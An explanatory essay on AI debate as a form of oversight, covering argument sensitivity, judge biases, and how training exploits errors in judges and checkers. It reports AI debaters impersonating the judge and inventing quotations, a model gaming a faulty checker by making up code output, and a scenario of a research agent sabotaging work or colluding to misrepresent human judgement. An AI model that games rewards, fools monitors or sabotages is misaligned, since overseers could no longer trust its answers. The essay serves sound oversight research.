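In the paper's example, an AI agent doing social science defends a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of the papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers do. If the assumption lacks majority support, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 answers are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of catching a false one is at least 17/66, or about 26 percent. For any number of papers, if Alice claims two thirds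 and the assumption lacks majority support, at least a sixth of all her answers are false, so Bob's chance is at least ⅙ ÷ ⅔ = ¼.

Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. One false answer would overturn the majority, and Bob would have a 2 percent chance of picking it to check. He can instead object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses without anyone checking a paper.

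### Calculating the sensitivity

The measure Bob uses is fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. A sensitive block is a set of Alice's answers that would change the conclusion if all of them were reversed. Bob gives each sensitive block B a weight w(B) and solves a linear program, an optimisation problem whose goal and limits are all sums:

maximise Σ w(B), where every w(B) ≥ 0 and, for each sub-claim i, the weights of all the sensitive blocks that contain i add up to at most 1.

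The maximum is ρ. It is large when Alice could hide a fatal set of errors in many different places. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimum. Here the dual gives each sub-claim i a weight t(i):

minimise Σ t(i), where every t(i) ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block B, the weights of the sub-claims in B add up to at least 1.

Bob uses these weights to pick a sub-claim, choosing sub-claim i with probability t(i)/ρ. If Alice's claim is false, her false answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would change the conclusion. The weights in this block add up to at least 1, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. He doesn't need to know which answers are false, so Alice can't win by hiding a flaw from him.

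In the example with 66 supporting papers, Bob gives each one a weight of 1/17. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them, so its weights sum to at least 1, as the dual requires. The total weight is 66/17, or about 3.9. As the number of papers grows, ρ approaches 4. With 50 supporting papers, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ = 50. If a claim requires all 99 sub-claims to be true, ρ = 99.

Short conjunctions can still pass. The dosing rule requires three sub-claims to be true, so ρ = 3, which is within a limit of 4. If it required ten, ρ would be 10 and Alice would lose.

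### How many times to repeat the debate

At each level, a debate on a false claim moves to another false claim with probability at least 1/ρ, so after d levels it reaches a false leaf answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, one debate exposes the lie with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64. If every claim splits into 99, the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaf questions.

One debate is therefore not enough. A 95 percent chance of exposing the lie requires 191 debates, the smallest N for which (63/64)ᴺ is at most 0.05. The table compares this case with more fragile arguments, assuming that Alice makes the same kind of claim at every level and the rules allow it.

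| What Alice claims at each level | False answers needed to mislead | ρ | ρ³ | Debates for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A majority, with 66 of 99 in favour | 17 | about 4 | 64 | 191 |
| A majority, with 50 of 99 in favour | 1 | 50 | 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| All 99 are true | 1 | 99 | 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

Each debate asks the judge one leaf question. For the last kind of argument, asking the judge every question in the tree would take less work than debate.

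Li and colleagues state that, in general, the number of debates needed is proportional to ρᵈ log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question. The logarithm makes the chance of missing a lie very small for long questions. They also prove that no protocol can do much better if asking questions is its only source of information about the judge. When every split has a sensitivity of at least 4 and the leaf questions are all different, any method that is right 95 percent of the time needs at least 58 answers at this depth.

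Unlike the 2025 protocol, this one guarantees that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every individual question.

### When the judge makes the mistake

The proofs assume that the judge answers every leaf question correctly. An honest Alice then never loses, so if Alice loses even once, she has lied. Li and colleagues do not analyse a judge who makes mistakes, but some consequences follow from simple arithmetic.

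If the judge errs at random on 10 percent of questions, an honest Alice will lose about 19 of 191 debates, so the organisers would have to compare her losses with the number the error rate predicts. In the example with ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice loses 10 percent of debates and a lying Alice may lose only 11.25 percent. Telling the two apart with a 5 percent risk of error in each direction takes about 6,600 debates. If revising flagged answers reduced the judge's random errors to 1 percent, about 760 debates would be enough. Correcting the judge and requiring stable arguments therefore work better together than either does alone.

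A dishonest Bob can also exploit systematic errors. If the judge is wrong about just one leaf question, Bob can ignore the prescribed probabilities and steer every debate towards it, so that Alice always loses even though her claim is true. The system could prevent this by drawing the sub-claims at random itself, so that the judge's one error would almost never come up. The published proofs don't need this change because they assume the judge is always right.

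A stable argument protects better against scattered errors than against concentrated ones. Suppose 66 of the 99 papers support the assumption, and a judge assesses all of them, making random errors 10 percent of the time. The majority is wrong only about twice in 100,000 attempts. But 17 errors in the same direction are enough to reverse it, and a judge who misunderstands one statistical method could easily make that many. In an argument with three such levels, 17³ = 4,913 errors in the worst places would reverse the conclusion, about 0.5 percent of the leaf answers.

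### One AI and a sample of its answers

In their July 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, one of which tells the truth. They ask whether a person could check a single AI instead.

Such a check has limits. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved that no short proof system works for every computation that relies on a black box giving random answers, even if the checker may question the AI over several rounds, and even if the AI has limited computing power. Intuitively, Chen and colleagues explain, if the result depends on every answer being right, the checker has to check every answer. One example is computing whether a million people gave an odd number of yes answers. In a debate, Bob could point to the wrong answer, but only if he could find it.

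Chen and colleagues therefore add an assumption, which in one version is that the computation is robust to changes in a fraction ε of the judge's answers. The AI does the whole computation and records each question with the answer it expects from the judge. It sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which stops it from altering entries later, and proves that the recorded answers lead to its result. The checker then picks 2/ε entries at random and asks the judge those questions.

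With ε = 1 percent, the judge answers 200 questions, however long the computation is. If more than 1 percent of the recorded answers are wrong, the chance that all 200 checks pass is at most 13.4 percent. Three independent rounds reduce this to about 0.2 percent. The guarantee depends on the AI being unable to break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give versions without that assumption, but in those the judge may have to answer more questions.

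Robustness also covers some of the judge's own mistakes. If the judge is wrong on no more than 1 percent of the questions in the computation, the result is the same as it would have been with correct answers. To achieve robustness, Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer, but this again does little about errors that the answers share.

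### A judge whose answers follow a formula

The other version requires only one question to the judge, but makes a much stronger assumption. It encodes questions and answers as numbers and assumes that all the judge's answers lie on a polynomial of low degree. In the simplest case, the polynomial is a straight line, so if the answers at points 1 and 2 are 3 and 5, the answer at point 3 has to be 7. For any low-degree polynomial, a limited number of answers likewise fixes all the others.

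The AI commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers. The checker picks a random point and asks whether the answer there is right. Two different low-degree polynomials can agree at only a few points, so if any recorded answer is wrong, checking a random point will almost certainly reveal it.

This is an extreme form of consistency, and people fall far short of it. The study by Carro and colleagues showed that a person's answers to even two related questions often don't match. A perfectly logical judge would fall short too, because logic can't derive a person's view on falls from their views on copyright and banana exports. The random point is another problem, because it usually doesn't correspond to any question that someone could write down.

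The method makes more sense for a database, which Chen and colleagues also have in mind, than for a human judge. Someone who holds every database entry can calculate the values in between, but doing the same for a judge would require the judge's answer to every possible question. Li and colleagues find it implausible that such methods could work for human judgement, because the methods would essentially require reading the code that produces it.

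### Questions that get no answer

Requiring stable arguments prevents some true claims from winning. If only one trial has tested the new dose in older patients, the case for the rule depends on that trial. Alice can divide the trial into a hundred sub-claims, but they are not a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no argument small or robust enough for debate to verify.

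In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice loses in the same way whether the judge rejects her answer or Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to a few wrong answers. The second kind of loss should not count as evidence that her claim is false. When people use the verdict to make a decision, it would make sense to record that loss as "no stable argument" and leave the question open.

Training could also push Alice to favour the quantity of evidence over its quality. One large, careful trial may be better evidence than 66 weak studies, but an argument that relies on that trial may fail the sensitivity test, while a majority of 66 studies to 33 passes. Scientists face a milder form of this problem. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, meta-analysts typically drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. A conclusion that depends on one study deserves caution, but readers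 do not automatically reject it.

Nobody knows how often the requirement would exclude a true claim. Barnes thinks debaters in the OpenAI experiments might have found more stable arguments by using independent lines of evidence. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau suggests testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof visible to the debaters but not the judge. Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence would look like for such questions.

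### Testing stability with people

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists stability among the assumptions its safety argument needs. AISI acknowledges in its research agenda that proving a protocol stable may not be possible, and calls for experiments on how small changes affect protocols with human participants. It knows of no earlier work on this question. AISI also asks researchers to try prover-estimator debate with people, which nobody had done when it wrote the agenda. Chen and colleagues want to know which real oversight tasks meet their robustness condition.

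An experiment could start with arguments small enough for people to answer every leaf question. The researchers would work out each argument's conclusion from those answers, then replace some of the answers and work it out again. Replacing a random 5 percent with the same judge's answers from another day would show how much noise affects the conclusions. Replacing every answer on one topic with a specialist's would show the effect of a shared misunderstanding. The researchers would also need to know the correct conclusions, because an argument can lead to the same wrong conclusion every time.

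Barnes argues for using well-trained judges who engage deeply with each case, and for testing whether they reach the right answer with very high reliability. A small but statistically significant improvement over a baseline would not show that. The most informative cases for studying stability would be those where Alice defends a true claim and must choose between a short argument that depends on every step and a longer one with redundant evidence.

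## Errors that consistent answers conceal

Suppose a judge always sides with the debater who sounds more technical. In the dosing debate, Alice cites "pharmacokinetic equivalence across age strata", while Bob says in plain words that the trial left out frail patients. The judge picks Alice. An auditor who repeats the debate a week later gets the same verdict, and swapping the order of the statements doesn't change it, because Alice still sounds more technical. If the auditor asks the opposite question, whether Alice's claim is false, the judge says no. The judge passes all these tests without having weighed the evidence. Contradictions give only a lower bound on a judge's error rate, and since this judge never contradicts itself, that bound is zero however often its verdicts are wrong.

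The judge's confidence might not reveal a habit of siding with the more technical debater either. A judge is calibrated if verdicts given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. People who know a subject tend to use its vocabulary, so suppose the more technical side is right in 80 percent of ordinary debates. A judge who always picks that side with 80 percent confidence is then perfectly calibrated. But if debaters learn to sound technical whichever answer they defend, vocabulary no longer indicates which answer is right. The judge is then right half the time, but still reports 80 percent confidence and gives no contradictory answers.

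### Rhetoric that moves human judges

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brown University, tested whether people have habits like this. It used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used rhetoric aimed at one of four biases: trusting jargon, trusting length, overlooking fallacies, or sticking to the first account of a case (anchoring). That side was right in half of these 64 debates. In the remaining four debates, neither side used such rhetoric. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

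The rhetoric moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The first speaker won 66.9 percent of verdicts when using the rhetoric and 49.7 percent when the opponent used it, and the shift is half that difference.

The estimates for the four types ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but the groups were too small for any of them to be statistically significant alone. Detecting a shift of 8.6 points with 80 percent probability takes about 250 people per type, and each type had between 72 and 76. The study is therefore evidence that these types of rhetoric sway people as a group, but not that a particular type, such as jargon, does.

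Liu and colleagues had also selected the debates for their effect on AI judges. They tested each debate on six AI models and kept it only if the rhetoric moved at least one model's verdict towards the side using it and moved none away. Unselected rhetoric might have less effect on people. However, training debaters would also select whatever works on the judge who decides the debates.

The first speaker won 70.8 percent of the plain debates, slightly more than when the first speaker used the rhetoric. Compared with the plain debates, only second speakers gained from the rhetoric. Just 72 people judged a plain debate, so this may be chance, but the effect could depend on speaking order, which a single figure would not show.

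The published counts imply that people named the culprit just over 51 percent of the time, both in the plain debates and in those with rhetoric. The rhetoric helped true and false accusations alike, so its effects on accuracy cancelled out, and accuracy alone would not have revealed its influence on people's judgements. The researchers could measure that influence only because they had moved the rhetoric from one side to the other while keeping the story the same.

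Few participants recognized the slanted rhetoric. When asked afterwards, 55 percent of those who had read it reported some bias in the debate, but so did 49 percent of those who had read a plain debate. Only 30 percent could say which side had used the rhetoric. They chose that side less often than other participants did (48 percent against 63), but they were no more accurate, because a slanted argument can still support the right answer. Even participants who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings on a seven-point scale were right less than half the time.

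Speaking order may matter more than any of the rhetoric. People were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. However, the truthful side spoke first in the same two stories throughout, so we can't tell from this study whether speaking order made the difference or those stories were easier.

People who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for other explanations. But 53 of the 56 physical-evidence explanations came from the two easier stories, which may account for some of the difference. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they choose a winner, but they did not test this remedy.

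### AI judges that repeat their errors

Because each participant judged only one debate, the Brown study doesn't show how consistent those people were. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured both consistency and bias in AI judges. They tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Each model compared two answers to each question, one of which was known to be better. The researchers then changed something, such as the order of the answers or the tone of one of them, and measured the share of verdicts that changed. They subtracted the share that changed when they repeated the original question, and called a model biased on a test only if the difference was clearly above 5 percentage points.

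Six of the eight models repeated more than 99.7 percent of their verdicts on one set of questions. All eight showed bias, each in three to eight of twelve tests. Kev, the model with the most biases, repeated every verdict. Solar, which had the fewest, changed about one verdict in ten when asked again, and this noise left seven of its tests unclear. A consistent judge may therefore appear more biased than an erratic one only because its bias is easier to measure.

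Good calibration did not stop the models from being swayed by claims about what other people preferred. On the same set of questions, a model called Perplexity Decider had an average gap of about 7 points between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, one of the smallest among the eight models. Yet when a note claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, the model changed 26 more of every 100 verdicts than would be expected by chance.

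Emotional language had the largest effect. When the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 percent. Bias against emotional language probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Both answers in this test reached the correct result and differed only in clarity, and the rewriting may also have made the better answer less clear.

The models distrusted answers with invented citations. Their typical accuracy rose from 66 to 81 percent when the worse answer had the citation, and fell to 41 percent when the better answer had it. A test that always put the citation on the worse answer would have made this bias look like skill. Lukassen and colleagues note that distrusting a fake citation may be sensible, and that only a test with real citations could show whether the models distrust them too much.

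Most of the verdicts that changed were close decisions. Across nine of the twelve tests, 30 percent of verdicts given with less than 60 percent probability changed, compared with 3 percent of those given with more than 90 percent. Sending uncertain verdicts to a second judge would catch many of these errors. It would miss the effects of emotional tone and of citations attached to the better answer, because these also reversed confident verdicts.

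### How a repeated error becomes a reward

Noise weakens the reward for being right but still leaves one. Let *a* be the probability that the judge accepts a wrong answer and *b* the probability that the judge rejects a right one. A right answer then earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong answer earns *a*, so the advantage of being right is

1 − *a* − *b*.

If both error rates are 10 percent, the advantage is 0.8 instead of 1. The system learns more slowly, but it still learns to be right. The advantage disappears only when the two error rates add up to 100 percent.

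Suppose the judge accepts every answer that contains jargon and assesses all others correctly. If 5 percent of wrong answers contain jargon when training starts, the judge initially accepts 5 percent of wrong answers. But adding jargon to a wrong answer turns a loss into a win, so training makes jargon more common. Once every answer contains jargon, the judge accepts them all, and correct answers earn no more reward than wrong ones.

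Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced both patterns in a controlled experiment. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an automatic checker to which they had added errors. Random errors mostly just slowed training. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a perfect checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, because the model learned to write code it couldn't run and make up the output.

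A checker's initial error rate did not predict how much harm it did. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results. Repeatedly rejecting correct answers did less harm. One model still improved under a checker that rejected every answer in English, once the model had learned to answer in Chinese.

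Using a perfect checker to assign rewards at every tenth step was enough to get the stalled models improving again. Preventing the collapse took a perfect checker at every second step, and in most cases the models still used the trigger alongside correct reasoning. If debate training behaves similarly, having experts decide a small share of the debates could limit the harm from a judge's bias without stopping debaters from exploiting it.

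Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such reward errors and similarly concluded that whether the system in training can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs at first. They also found limits to how well noise averages out. One model reached 72 percent accuracy on a mathematics test when rewards were reversed for 40 percent of questions, compared with 76 percent without noise, but another collapsed at 30 percent. With a fixed training budget, even random errors can lower the final result.

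### What an opponent adds

None of those arithmetic experiments included an opponent. In a debate, Bob can point out that Alice's jargon hides a mistake, or he can use more jargon himself. Both happened when Kenton and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics problems.

Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of her answers did this. The AI judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and mostly repeated her steps. With Bob present, Alice did not develop this habit, and accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. The peak was also two points higher, which closed about 45 percent of the gap to a model trained with the answer key. Keeping accuracy stable matters more than raising the peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked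 and training should stop.

Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but he earned more when Alice lost, and by late training he rarely conceded anything. Against a weaker version of the judge, which could write fewer than fifty words and had no hidden reasoning, he invented quotations from Alice's answer. Letting Alice reply made that judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. Kenton and colleagues still think that debate training will by default teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They limited critiques to 150 words, but this also prevents Bob from fully explaining subtle mistakes. They report that another team, using easier mathematics problems, found that accuracy rose while the critic's exploitation of the judge got worse.

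Debate can also reduce the most dangerous kind of error, accepting a wrong solution, before any training takes place. Elasky and colleagues measured how accurately AI judges labelled solutions, without training anything on the labels. In the three model pairings where a critic helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. A single critique worked as well as a full debate with rebuttals. This differs from the result for the weak judge in the training experiment, probably because these critics had not been trained to win and seldom invented objections that a rebuttal could correct.

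In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, the judge checked less for itself. When one judge heard only from the AI that had written the solution, it worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts. With a critic present, this fell to 16 to 31 percent, and the judge mostly summarised what each side had said. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend testing, before anyone relies on debate, whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

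These numbers come from AI judges and may not hold for people. The effect of the reward should carry over, because training reinforces whatever the judge accepts, whether the judge is a person or a model. Kenton and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues showing that training on human feedback can encourage convincing but wrong answers. Researchers can also use the audit to test whether people check a critic's claims or just repeat them.

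The effects could be larger or smaller when debates rely on human judgement. A person would probably notice if nine in ten answers impersonated them, and could adapt, whereas the AI judge in the training experiment never changed. But if a model trained to predict human verdicts decided most debates, it would average out the noise in a person's judgements, learn their consistent biases and repeat the same errors until someone retrained it.

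### Human judgement in a safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* shows where such errors would matter in an argument that a system is safe. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Debate is a shortcut for a full computation in which a judge answers every leaf question. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same results as this computation and that the computation is mostly right.

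Human judgement enters the argument at the leaf questions. The developer has to defend the claims that people's answers to these questions have limited systematic error compared with reality, and that the model simulating those people during training has limited systematic error compared with them.

Under the sketch, the claim about people needs evidence from trial debates. In subjects such as mathematics, developers could compare human judgements with known answers. Elsewhere, they could at least check whether the judgements look reasonable or show known biases, as the Brown study did. According to the sketch, however, results from mathematics may not apply to other subjects, and people may have undiscovered biases. The main worry about the simulation is that the model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. The sketch suggests testing whether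 the model can deceive in this way, but leaves open whether that argument would work for a very capable model.

Systematic error would also weaken two of the sketch's safeguards. Developers would debate each of the agent's final papers several times and use the paper only if it passed every time. If a debate misses a flaw 10 percent of the time and the misses are independent, five debates would all miss it once in 100,000 cases. But if the judge's bias causes the miss, five debates may be no better than one. The second safeguard is to keep training the agent while it works, but this training would use the same kind of reward, so a bias in the reward would continue to shape the agent's behaviour.

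### A reliability report

Someone relying on a judge's verdicts needs to know more than how often they contradict each other. Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting standard for automatic reward checkers, and much of it would suit human judges. The table combines parts of that standard with measures from the studies above. No debate experiment with people appears to have reported all of these measures.

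| Entry | How to measure it | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | Repeated and related questions | A minimum for the error rate |
| Accuracy | Debates on questions with known answers | False claims accepted and true ones rejected |
| Calibration | Confidence ratings in those debates | Misplaced confidence |
| Effect of irrelevant features | Jargon, length or order moved from one side to the other | Biases that repetition misses |
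| Right-to-wrong changes | Answers before and after a debate or a revision | Harm that a stable average conceals |
| Errors on trained debaters' questions | Expert review at the start and end of training | Errors the debaters have learned to cause |

Auditors should break accuracy down by type of debate, because an average can hide a bias. Suppose the truthful side sounds more technical in three quarters of the test debates. A judge who is right in 95 percent of those and 35 percent of the rest is right in 80 percent overall. If the judge reports 80 percent confidence throughout, calibration also looks perfect overall, even though the judge is underconfident in the first group and badly overconfident in the second. Auditors should also report accepted false claims separately from rejected true ones, because rewarding falsehoods does more damage in training.

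To measure the effect of an irrelevant feature, the auditor should show the two versions of a debate to different people, as Liu and colleagues did, because a judge who sees both may remember the first. This measures a group's bias, but measuring a single judge's bias would require many pairs of debates on different topics, with repeated debates as a baseline.

The auditor should record right-to-wrong changes separately because accuracy can stay almost the same while many people give up correct answers, as Carro and colleagues' consultancy results showed. The auditor should also record which side each change favoured. If a judge changes 20 answers and 18 of the changes favour the more technical side, the auditor should suspect that technical vocabulary is swaying the judge, even if half of those changes were corrections.

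The questions that trained debaters produce are the hardest to audit, because most have no known answer. An auditor can have the trained debaters argue questions whose answers the auditor knows, with one debater assigned to the false side. This shows how well they can mislead the judge, though perhaps only on subjects where answers are easy to check. The auditor can also have experts review a random sample of the leaf questions from actual training. If the experts find 10 errors among 200 answers from the start of training and 30 among 200 from the end, the error rate has risen from 5 to 15 percent. That difference is too large to put down to chance, yet the contradiction rate might not have changed.

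A reliability report also goes out of date when the debaters improve. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI checker that caught 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a stronger model's. The report should therefore name the version of the debaters the judge faced, and developers should repeat the tests whenever they train new debaters.
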